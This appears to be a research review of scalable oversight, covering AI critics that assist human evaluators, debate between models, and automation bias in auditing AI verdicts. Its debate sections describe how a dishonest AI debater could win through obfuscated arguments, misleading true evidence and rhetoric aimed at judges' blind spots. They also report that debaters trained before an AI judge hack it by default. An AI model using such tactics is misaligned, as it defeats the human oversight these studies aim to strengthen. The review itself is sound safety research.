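*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes an early test by OpenAI researchers. Paid labellers read a summary of one aspect of a long passage and wrote as many criticisms of the summary as they could. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight criticisms from a language model and could adopt any of them with a click. The same model had written some of the summaries, and people had written the rest. Some of the human-written summaries were honest attempts, while others contained a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw that the writer had recorded.

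Labellers found the deliberate flaw in a misleading summary 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% of the time without it, and took about as long either way. The people who wrote the summaries judged 71% of the criticisms valid when labellers had help and 73% when they did not. Labellers with help wrote more criticisms, and the number of valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary. Based on these figures, the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39, so labellers gained roughly two valid criticisms for each additional invalid one.

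The experiment did not measure the false-alarm rate, which here means how often people criticised a flawless summary. This matters because the model had to produce criticisms even when it found nothing to criticise.

Two years later, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to criticise code. They used two sets of bugs. For the first, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one. The researchers asked them to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The second set contained mistakes that ChatGPT had made itself and a contractor had noticed earlier. These were less severe and easier for people to find.

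Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience then reviewed the code, typically spending about 50 minutes on each example. Some wrote their reviews from scratch, and others started from a CriticGPT review that they could edit. CriticGPT alone caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors alone. On ChatGPT's own mistakes, contractors who started from a CriticGPT review missed fewer serious problems than contractors without help, and other contractors preferred the assisted reviews to the unassisted ones in 60% of comparisons.

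However, these joint reviews were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. The contractors mainly helped by removing false claims. Contractors working alone invented the fewest bugs and raised the fewest trivial complaints, followed by contractors with CriticGPT, CriticGPT alone and then ChatGPT. Critics that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones, because a longer list is more likely to contain both.

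McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a much lower rating. Second raters who saw no criticism lowered the rating of "flawless" answers that much only 6% of the time. The comparison probably overstates how much CriticGPT helps, because the 24% covers only answers it had objected to, and those raters had just read its objections.

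Criticism helped people much less when they had to choose between answers. In another experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to choose between two solutions to a difficult programming problem, only one of which worked. They saw criticism of both solutions but could not run the code. The criticism did not significantly improve their choices.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, report large gains on a similar task, mostly from reading a model's answers rather than criticism of them. The 32 participants, all graduates, scored 44% on hard mathematics questions and 34% on English questions when they worked alone. After reading two answers from Qwen2.5-72B, a Chinese open-weight model, they scored 69% and 67%. When they also read two of its criticisms of those answers, they scored 70% and 64%, which is one more right answer out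 of 64 in mathematics and two fewer in English. Criticism from a smaller, weaker model helped somewhat more, adding 3 percentage points in mathematics and 8 in English.

### Reviewers search less when they have a list

A list of faults can also discourage people from looking for others. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues inserted 48 problems, from duplicated code to logical errors, into 12 small programs. They compared 72 reviews by 29 developers, who worked without help, started from a ChatGPT review, or started from a review that listed every inserted problem. They told the last group that its review was also machine-made.

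ChatGPT's reviews contained an average of 42% of the inserted problems. Developers who started from them reported a median of 50%, exactly the same as developers without help. If the developers had searched as well as before and added what ChatGPT found, they should have reported about 71%:

1 − (0.50 × 0.58) = 0.71

This calculation assumes that how easily ChatGPT finds a problem is unrelated to whether a developer would find it. If ChatGPT had found only problems that the developers would have caught anyway, the expected figure would be 50%. But ChatGPT's reviews also changed where developers looked. Those who started from the reviews commented on 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for those without help, and mostly kept to the places ChatGPT had pointed out. They kept an average of 7.1 of its 8.8 points, many of them minor.

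Developers who received the complete list reported nearly all the inserted problems. A review therefore depended heavily on the list the developer started with. Even the complete list saved no time, because developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the person has finished their own. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a planned trial with 50 students that uses this order. Developers may not welcome this order, though. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, where developers generally preferred to have the AI's review at the start.

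People also miss many errors in the criticism itself. *EduPanel* (2026) had experts check the judgements of three AI agents that assessed teaching videos together. The experts caught 44% of the errors the researchers had planted in the agents' output and flagged 10% of the correct judgements, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 51% of the errors where the agents reported something that was not there, but 40% of those where the agents missed something.

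### Labels, explanations and evidence

Google DeepMind researchers tested which parts of an AI fact-check help people most (*Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). Participants judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. A second model, trained for fact-checking, split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. One group had no help, and nine others saw different parts or arrangements of this output. One of these arrangements, a short debate, did not raise accuracy.

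The main analysis covers 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence. The assistant's verdicts were right for 60.5% of them, while participants without help were right for 67.3%. Search results with selected quotations raised participants' accuracy to 73.3% (p = 0.023). No other form of help, including search results without the quotations, significantly improved accuracy.

The results also show whether people caught the assistant's errors. In the table below, a flag means a participant's answer differed from the assistant's verdict, even if the participant never saw it. The "about 45%" follows from the published accuracy figures, and the last two columns come from the formulas for d′ and c.

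| What participants saw | Accuracy | Wrong verdicts flagged | Right verdicts flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 61.5% | 28.7% | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 64.0% | 20.7% | 1.18 | 0.23 |
| Search results, quotations, explanation and verdict | 69.8% | about 45% | 14% | 0.95 | 0.60 |

The quotations helped people tell right verdicts from wrong ones. Adding the explanation and verdict removed most of that gain and made people much more reluctant to disagree with the assistant. A verdict label alone helped when it was right and did no significant harm when it was wrong, but a wrong label with a confidence score did significant harm.

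One reason may be that people look at the evidence less often when they also have a written explanation. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026) found this among people checking claims, though they did turn to the evidence when the explanation seemed flawed. This gives them little protection against a wrong explanation that seems sound.

Quotations are promising, but the case for them isn't settled. Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of help with the same unaided group, so a single result at p = 0.023 is modest evidence. In a later round, when participants from the same pool had become much better at the task with practice, quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing them everything, including the verdict and a confidence score, made them significantly less accurate than giving them no help.

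### What a false alarm costs

Current critic models catch nearly every bug in short programs, so false alarms are now much of the downside of using them. Farrag had six models review short Python and Java programs, asking either for a verdict alone or for a verdict with an explanation and a fix. The models missed about 1% of buggy programs with either prompt. They wrongly rejected 3.7% of correct programs when asked for a verdict alone, and 5.9% when also asked for an explanation and a fix.

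Before corrections to the benchmark, those false-alarm rates were 10.6% and 16.0%. Many of the faults that critics seemed to have invented were real. Farrag confirmed defects in 79 programs that had passed an earlier check of the benchmark's labels, and critics had named many of those defects. An auditor who dismisses an unfamiliar objection as a false alarm can make the same mistake.

Suppose an auditor receives criticism of 1,000 programs, 100 of which have a bug. The times below are assumptions, because Farrag did not time anyone. When the critic explains where a real bug is, confirming it takes 5 minutes, because the auditor can run the failing case. Dismissing a false alarm takes 20 minutes, because the auditor must be confident that nothing is wrong. When the critic gives only a verdict, every flagged program takes 20 minutes. The last row describes an invented critic that catches the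 one remaining bug but raises twice as many false alarms.

| Type of criticism | Buggy programs flagged (of 100) | Correct programs flagged (of 900) | Auditor's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 99 | 33 | 44 hours |
| Verdict, explanation and fix | 99 | 53 | 26 hours |
| The same, from a more suspicious critic | 100 | 106 | 44 hours |

Asking for explanations produces 20 more false alarms, which take 400 minutes to dismiss. The explanations are worthwhile if they save the auditor more than about 4 minutes on each of the 99 real bugs. The more suspicious critic finds one more bug but adds nearly 18 hours of work, which is worthwhile only if a missed bug would do serious harm.

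When bugs are rarer, the auditor takes longer to find each one. If only 10 of the 1,000 programs have a bug, a critic with the same error rates will flag all 10, along with about 58 correct programs. About 85% of the flags are then false, and the auditor spends two hours per bug found, up from 16 minutes.

An auditor could save this time by applying every proposed fix unread. Farrag's results suggest that this would repair about 92 of the 100 buggy programs, at least well enough to pass their tests. But 29% of the fixes to correct programs broke them or failed to run, so the auditor would also damage about 15 of those programs. Careful checking has to improve on that result enough to justify 26 hours of work.

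### Can a critic find what the first model missed?

A critic may miss the same errors as the model it criticises, especially if the two are copies of one model. Saunders and colleagues tested this case with a critic that had written some of the summaries itself. People found fault with 78% of those summaries when they saw its criticisms and with 54% when they did not. A model can evidently point out problems in its own work, perhaps because recognising a mistake is easier than avoiding it. The evidence is incomplete because the researchers had a record of the real flaws only for the misleading summaries written by people, not for the model's own.

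Shared blind spots look more serious on hard problems. McAleese and colleagues asked people to choose between two programs for problems so hard that ChatGPT needed many attempts to solve them. The critic, which had only one attempt, could not spot the bugs in the failed solutions.

Several different critics catch more errors than one, but they still miss some. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, which were also the flaw that people noticed least often in the experiment by Park and colleagues. Litvak did not count false alarms, which would also increase with more critics.

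A critic with blind spots can still help an auditor, even if it is worse at finding faults overall, as long as it finds some that the auditor would have missed. In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, people rated the model's criticisms as helpful less often than human ones, but labellers found more flaws when they had the model's criticisms. The DeepMind assistant was less accurate than participants on the 280 difficult sentences, but its quotations improved their judgement. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), one scientist thought that a paper's human reviewers were very good and that the AI reviewers surpassed them only in checking the code.

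A better critic is not enough either. CriticGPT found more inserted bugs than the contractors did, but it also reported more bugs that didn't exist, so it helps little if the auditor can't tell which are real. The contractors rarely added their own comments to its reviews, and the developers who started from ChatGPT's reviews mostly checked the places it had flagged. An error that the critic misses may therefore be harder for the auditor to catch than if they had started without a review.

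## Do people judge more accurately after reading a debate between models?

When models debate assigned sides, each can reply to the other's objections, which a critic's list of faults doesn't allow. The auditor can then see whether an objection is still convincing after the reply. This helps only if people who couldn't have settled the question without help tend to find sound arguments convincing and unsound ones unconvincing after reading the replies.

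### Why a false claim should be harder to defend

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, introduced the idea of supervising AI through debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They proposed a game in which two models answer a question and take turns making short statements to persuade a human judge, and only one can win. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, models that play the game many times should learn that honesty is the best way to win.

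The argument for debate is that a false conclusion must depend on a false premise or a faulty step. The opponent points out this error, and the first model has to defend it with further reasons, which must also contain an error, but about something narrower. Eventually the models disagree about a point small enough for the judge to check.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Suppose a model gives a false count of the primes below one million, and the judge has no time to count them. The model must also give the count for the lower half of the range, and subtracting that from the total gives the count for the upper half. Because the total is false, the count for at least one half is also false, and the opponent identifies a false one. The model splits that half in the same way, and so on. After about 20 rounds, the dispute is over whether one particular number is prime,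 which the judge can check.

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, provides a general version of the argument. A judge with limited computing time can solve problems in the class P without help and check a proposed solution to any problem in the class NP. If two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in board games of limited length. Irving and colleagues describe this as an analogy, since human judges make mistakes and no real model plays perfectly.

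"AI Safety via Debate" tested debate on images of handwritten digits, with a small image classifier as the judge instead of a person. The classifier saw only six pixels of each image. When those pixels were chosen at random, it identified the digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest program and a lying program took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to name its digit in advance, the honest program won for 88.9% of the images. That fell to 74.4% when the liar could adapt its claim to the pixels already revealed.

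The original proposal lets each model choose its answer, so both may defend the same one and neither has to lie. Researchers in most later experiments assign the sides so that there is always a false case to test.

Under the proposal, judges must also follow an unusual rule. A debater needs to refute only one of its opponent's points, because the debate would become impossibly long if every point needed an answer. Irving and colleagues suspect that people will find this unnatural. A judge may still believe a debater's more stirring point after seeing its weaker one refuted.

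### How a false claim could win anyway

A model defending a false conclusion may be able to make an argument too tangled to refute, which researchers call the problem of obfuscated arguments. Suppose the argument has two hundred plausible steps. The opposing model may identify the conclusion as false and still be unable to find the faulty step. Splitting the argument in half doesn't help unless the opponent can identify which half contains the fault. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) designed a form of debate to avoid this, in which the debaters break a problem into simpler subproblems, but their work is theoretical and involved no human judges.

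Even if the opponent finds the fault, the judge may not understand it. Irving and colleagues imagine debaters who narrow a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long to a single inference in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied.

True statements can also mislead. In the digit game, the liar had to show real pixels but could choose ones that made a 5 look like an 8. The theoretical paper *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that in some debates, misleading arguments may let a compelling lie beat the correct answer.

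Predictable errors by the judge may be the most serious threat to debate. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), argues that debaters can steer their arguments towards a judge's blind spots. Random errors give neither side a lasting advantage, but a dishonest debater can exploit a judge who always trusts technical language. UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* also identifies systematic human error as a weak point of debate.

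*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, October 2026) shows that rhetoric can exploit such errors. In the experiment, 369 people each read one debate about a detective story they had not seen. One model accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, with no verdict given. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to make them longer, add jargon, include logical fallacies or rely on information introduced early. The rewriting favoured the true accusation in half of these debates and the false one in the other half.

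The rewriting moved people's choices towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Switching the rhetoric from one side to the other would therefore change about 17 choices in 100. The study was too small to show which kind of rhetoric worked.

Some of that effect may be legitimate, because the longer versions also contained an extra supporting reason. Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it swayed at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the other, so rhetoric chosen without this filter would probably have less effect. But training a model to win debates would select rhetoric in a similar way, since the model would learn to repeat whatever had worked.

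Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that when models are trained to debate before an AI judge, "hacking the judge is the default outcome" unless developers restrict the debaters. Limiting the debaters' contributions to 150 words prevented the hacking, but this limit may leave a critic without enough room to explain a subtle error.

### Early experiments and the hidden text

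In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues published two early tests with human judges, using debates of one or two turns about difficult reading-comprehension questions. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* reports that people who read arguments for different answers did no better than those who didn't read them.

The first clear gain came a year later, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote short passages, which the software highlighted so that judges knew the wording was genuine. Judges could also ask the debaters questions, and they decided when to end the debate. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser defends an assigned answer.

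Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04) when the arguments came from people, mostly members of New York University's debate team. When the arguments came from GPT-4, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, so debates between copies of the model gave no advantage over consultancies.

GPT-4 debated poorly. It quoted less than half as much of the story as people did, often repeated its quotations and rarely engaged with its opponent's points. It was also worse than people at misleading judges, who chose the right answer 87% of the time when a GPT-4 adviser argued for the wrong one, compared with 60% when a human adviser did. An opponent adds little when the judge can already tell that the adviser is wrong. Current models argue much better than GPT-4 did in 2023, so the debates between people may now be a better guide to how debates between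 models would affect judges' accuracy.

In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used the same kind of hidden text with models they had optimised to be persuasive. Human judges reached up to 88% accuracy, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). AI judges reached 76% with debate and 54% without it, according to Quanta Magazine.

The hidden text matters because each genuine quotation tells the judge something new, so judges might improve even if they ignored the arguments. Michael and colleagues provide some evidence against this explanation. Their human consultants quoted more of the story than the debaters did (5.8% compared with 3.5%), yet judges judged less accurately with consultants. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can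 quote the passage that a dishonest debater leaves out.

The judge also has to be able to tell that quotations are genuine, or a liar could invent them. Irving and colleagues compare a debate without reliable evidence to an argument about how a coin landed when nobody reveals the coin. Other checkable evidence can serve the same purpose. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions links to scientific papers and code that the judge can run.

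These results apply more to auditors who can't read all of the source themselves. A tenant with a three-page lease can find clause 9 without help, so a debate that quotes it saves only a few minutes. Someone auditing a conclusion about thousands of pages of contracts is much closer to the judges in these experiments, because they don't have time to read the source even if they have access to it.

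The evidence from AI judges is much less favourable to debate when the debaters have no information that the judge lacks. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that earlier work found debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy in mathematics, coding and logic than in tasks with a passage hidden from the judge. According to a later review of the field, debate helped in their own experiments only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

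Judges also make mistakes that an opponent cannot prevent. In the debates that judges got wrong in Michael and colleagues' study, the honest debater often failed to use important evidence (46% of cases). But judges also overlooked a clear argument from the honest side (38%) or stopped after one round (25%), before anyone could answer the opening statements. An auditor could likewise judge too early by reading only the beginning of a finished transcript.

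### Debate compared with a single adviser

Rahman and colleagues tested debates between models on a subject people already had opinions about. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether factual claims about the disease were true. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. The right answers came from scientific papers.

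Participants gave an initial judgement, then took part in either a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or a consultancy with one copy. The models could cite reference sources, and participants could question them over three rounds but saw no verdict. Each format had 448 sessions.

Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The difference between the final scores was significant (p < 0.01). Among people with mainstream views, debate led by 15.2 points, partly because consultancy made them less accurate. Among sceptics, debate led by 4.7 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2).

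Debate was also less likely to turn a right judgement into a wrong one. Among people with mainstream views, this happened in 8.6% of debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of consultancy sessions.

d′ and c can be calculated from the paper's results for right and wrong consultants. An answer counts as a flag if it differed from the one the consultant defended, which the participant did not know before the conversation. The debates had no position to accept or flag, so the table assumes that a system had announced a verdict participants never saw. It also assumes they were equally accurate whether that verdict was right or wrong, which makes c zero.

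| | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before consultancy | 60.9% | 38.1% | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| After consultancy | 37.4% | 16.1% | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Before debate | 63.2% | 36.8% | 0.67 | 0 |
| After debate | 70.1% | 29.9% | 1.05 | 0 |

Talking to a single adviser hardly changed how well people told right answers from wrong ones, but it made them much more willing to agree with the adviser. They rejected 61% of the wrong answers before hearing the case for them and 37% afterwards. People became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they read and questioned two models arguing opposite sides.

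This is the best evidence so far that a debate between models can help people catch errors, but the comparison is with a single adviser who is wrong half the time, far more often than most systems people would use. The same data allow a rough estimate of how accurate a single adviser would have to be to match debate.

When the consultant defended the right answer, participants ended up right in 183 of 218 sessions, or 83.9%. When it defended the wrong answer, they ended up right in 86 of 230, or 37.4%. If an adviser is right in a proportion p of cases, and these two rates stay the same, participants' accuracy will be:

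0.839p + 0.374(1 − p)

Setting this equal to the 70.1% that participants achieved with debate gives:

p = (0.701 − 0.374) / (0.839 − 0.374) ≈ 0.70

A single adviser that is right more than about 70% of the time would therefore leave people at least as accurate as debate did. Treating the sessions as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 58% to 83% for the 70% estimate, but the true interval is probably wider because each participant judged several claims.

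| Adviser's accuracy | People's accuracy with the adviser | People's accuracy with debate | Accepting every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.7% | 70.1% | 50% |
| 70% | 70.0% | 70.1% | 70% |
| 90% | 79.3% | 70.1% | 90% |

The calculation assumes that people would treat a reliable adviser the same way they treated one that was wrong half the time. They would probably learn to trust it and agree with it more often, whether it was right or wrong. The debate column also assumes that people would judge debates just as well on the questions a good system gets wrong, which may be unusually hard.

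Besides accuracy, an auditor has to consider how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose an adviser that is 90% accurate gives 1,000 answers. At the rates above, people who talk to the adviser would catch 37 of the 100 errors and wrongly reject about 145 right answers. People who follow a debate on each question would catch 70 errors and wrongly reject about 269 right answers. Debate would therefore catch 33 more errors but cause about 125 more false alarms, so it is better if a missed error does more than about 3.8 times as much harm as a false alarm.

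### Debates without a source to check

Participants in the study by Rahman and colleagues could question the debaters, which an auditor with a finished transcript cannot do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2026 experiment that comes closer to the auditor's position. Participants received completed transcripts of debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. Each copy defended an assigned statement over three rounds, in at most 100 words per round. The debates ended without a verdict, and the researchers told participants not to look anything up.

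The questions were about science and technology. In one debate, a model correctly argued that an American ban on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s had constrained an existing market, citing Concorde. Its opponent replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. With no document to check these confident assertions against, a reader would have to remember Concorde to know which model was right.

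The paper covers 507 human judgements across five experiments. It also covers AI judges, whose results were mixed. In the main debate experiment, 92 people chose between two statements, read a debate about them and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), with 19 people switching from the wrong statement to the right one and 4 switching the other way. A separate group of 80 people questioned a single adviser. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, with 16 switching to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one.

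The improvement with debate is real, but the final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. Of the 92 people, 53 were right, and guessing would produce 46 on average. Guessing would also produce a result at least that far from 46 about one time in six, and the 95% interval for the score runs from 47% to 67%. Part of the improvement only brought people back up to 50%, because they had started below it.

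Participants in two of the study's other experiments also read a debate and gave their own judgement before discussing it with anyone. Across all three groups, 157 of 324 people (48.5%) were right before reading the debate and 190 (58.6%) were right afterwards. The interval for the second figure is 53% to 64%, so people did better than chance after reading the debates, though about four in ten were still wrong.

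Whether debate beats consultancy here is less clear. Carro and colleagues report that accuracy rose significantly with debate but not with consultancy, which doesn't test the difference between the two. The final scores were 57.6% for debate and 48.8% for consultancy, a difference of 8.9 points with an interval from −6 to 24. Using all 324 readers of debates, the difference is 9.9 points, with an interval from −2 to 22.

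The improvements in accuracy are compatible with the advantage for debate that Rahman and colleagues found, but are not strong enough to confirm it independently. In the main experiment, the debate group improved more than the consultancy group (p ≈ 0.03 in a simple test, without correction for the number of comparisons in the paper). But the debate group started ten points lower and so had more room to improve. With all 324 readers, the p-value is about 0.10.

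Prior beliefs made a large difference to accuracy, as Irving and colleagues had feared. Carro and colleagues first asked participants about the general topic, for example whether supersonic aircraft had ever flown reliably. In the main experiment, participants who had the general fact right went from 61.7% accuracy on the specific question before the debate to 70.2% after it. Those who had it wrong improved much more, from 20.0% to 44.4%, but still ended below chance.

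Another group read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. They scored 58.4%, not significantly better than chance. The paper suggests that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions, because people who answered the debated question scored about the same, 57.6%. But the interval for the difference between the two groups runs from −15 to 13 points, so the data are also compatible with the benefit being substantially smaller on related questions.

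### Confidence, voting and discussion

People become more confident after reading a debate, and their confidence is a better guide to their accuracy than it is after consultancy. In the main experiment by Carro and colleagues, average confidence rose from 58 to 68 on a 100-point scale with debate. It rose more with consultancy, from 57 to 73, even though accuracy did not improve.

Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if they were right and 0 if they were wrong. Lower scores are better, and always claiming to be 50% sure would score 0.25. Participants scored 0.231 after debate, slightly better than that baseline, and 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse than the baseline.

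Highly confident readers were right more often, but they still made many mistakes. Carro and colleagues found that people who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all readers in the same analysis. Only 27.6% of judgements reached that level of confidence. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges who were at least 95% sure after a debate between humans were right 88% of the time. An auditor could check further when unsure, but should not stop checking just because they feel confident.

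Asking several people may help more than relying on one confident reader. Carro and colleagues took people who had separately read the same debate, sorted them afterwards into 72 groups of three and counted their votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident people's votes raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. The 65.3% was the highest accuracy that people reached in the study, but it was only slightly better than a simple majority, with 47 of the 72 groups right instead of 45.

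Most of the benefit of voting needs no special explanation. If three people each have a probability p of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 0.586, the accuracy of all 324 readers, the formula gives 62.8%, almost exactly what Carro and colleagues found. It also explains why voting could not improve accuracy before the debate, since a majority is wrong more often than an individual when p is below 0.5.

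Voting also fails when people share a mistake. After the debate, groups in which most people were wrong about the general fact reached 41.7% accuracy by simple majority, compared with 83.3% for the other groups. Voudouris proposes juries of human judges to partly counter debaters that exploit a judge's blind spots, but warns that when jurors have the same bias, combining their votes can amplify it. Three auditors with the same training may therefore be a weaker safeguard than they seem.

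Discussion did not clearly improve judges' accuracy. In one experiment, small groups read a debate and then talked for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator encouraging everyone to take part. Their accuracy was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards. In another, each person exchanged arguments with two AI models, and accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Average confidence rose by about five points in both experiments.

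## What happens when the transcript comes with a verdict?

In most of the debate experiments, readers chose between two answers without knowing which one an AI system would have given, whereas an auditor normally knows. For example, a tenant who asks when the notice period ends sees that the software answered 1 April, and also knows that the software is usually right about leases. This information is useful, but it can change how the tenant reads the arguments.

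If a system is right 78% of the time, an auditor who hasn't yet read the transcript should put the odds that its verdict is right at about 3.5 to 1. In the COVID-19 debates that Rahman and colleagues tested without a verdict, people ended up on the right side about 70% of the time. A reader's impression that one side has won is therefore about 2.3 times as likely when that side is right as when it is wrong (0.70/0.30). If the impression goes against the verdict, the odds fall to about 1.5 to 1, which still gives the verdict a 60% chance of being right. If the impression supports the verdict, that chance rises to 89%.

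An auditor who has to pick an answer should therefore stay with this system's verdict even after finding the case against it more convincing, so deferring to a machine is not always a bias. But when the auditor finds that case more convincing, the chance that the verdict is wrong rises from 22% to 40%, which is often reason enough to check further. A debate could be a good way to decide which conclusions to check, even if it rarely justifies overturning one.

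This calculation works only if the auditor judges the debate independently of the verdict. An auditor who finds the argument for 1 April convincing partly because the software chose that date counts the verdict twice.

### How readily people follow a wrong verdict

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people as evidence that automation bias comes partly from a preference for mental shortcuts. In that experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), each participant saw ten tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports. Each table came with a figure presented as the AI's, which the participant had to accept or flag. The researchers had written the figures themselves, modelling the errors on ones a language model had made in earlier work.

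Half of the participants also had to enter the correct figure whenever they flagged one as wrong. They flagged less often than the other half, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66% (p = 0.028), although the abstract presents their less frequent flagging as a harmful shortcut. Four of the seven tables that counted towards the score contained an error, so accuracy could rise only if the false-alarm rate fell by at least a third more than the detection rate did. After adjusting for participants' characteristics, Beck and colleagues found no difference in accuracy, so the extra work did not clearly make people worse at auditing.

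Attitudes mattered more, with people who liked AI and automation missing more errors than sceptics did. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference. People whose first three tables were all wrong were not noticeably more careful with the next seven than people whose first three were all right.

The kind of error mattered too. People caught 82% of misspelled or invented figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or column, which they could find by comparing the figure with the table. They caught only 31% of errors that broke the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, even though those rules were at the bottom of every screen. Overlooking clause 9 is an error of this last kind.

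Everyone in this experiment saw a suggestion, so it can't show how many errors people would have caught without one. Other research makes that comparison. The University of Washington (2025) describes a hiring experiment in which people showed little bias when they chose candidates unaided, but followed a severely biased AI's recommendations about 90% of the time. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated diagnosis study in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were unaided.

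Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for doctors whose recommendations contained no errors. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%.

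These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If the errors lowered accuracy only in the other three, the doctors' first choice was right in only about 62% of those. The effect on doctors who read the bad advice may have been larger, since NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. But the comparison group received error-free advice rather than none, so the trial shows how errors in the advice affected accuracy but can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

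A reader study by Dratsch and colleagues has the same limitation. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced rated 79.7% correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced, who rated 82.3% correctly when the suggestion was right, rated only 45.5% correctly when it was wrong.

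People can also trust advice too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with members of the public. Participants made an identification, saw advice from an AI or another source, and could then change their answer. In both groups, participants rejected correct advice that contradicted their first answer significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice. Committing to an answer before seeing the advice may have made them less willing to change it.

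*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all had experts working on realistic tasks, and the survey suggests that many other participants had no incentive to review the AI's advice properly. That may explain some of the results from online workers. It explains less well why the bonus failed in Beck and colleagues' experiment, or the results of the trial of doctors, who were working on medical cases.

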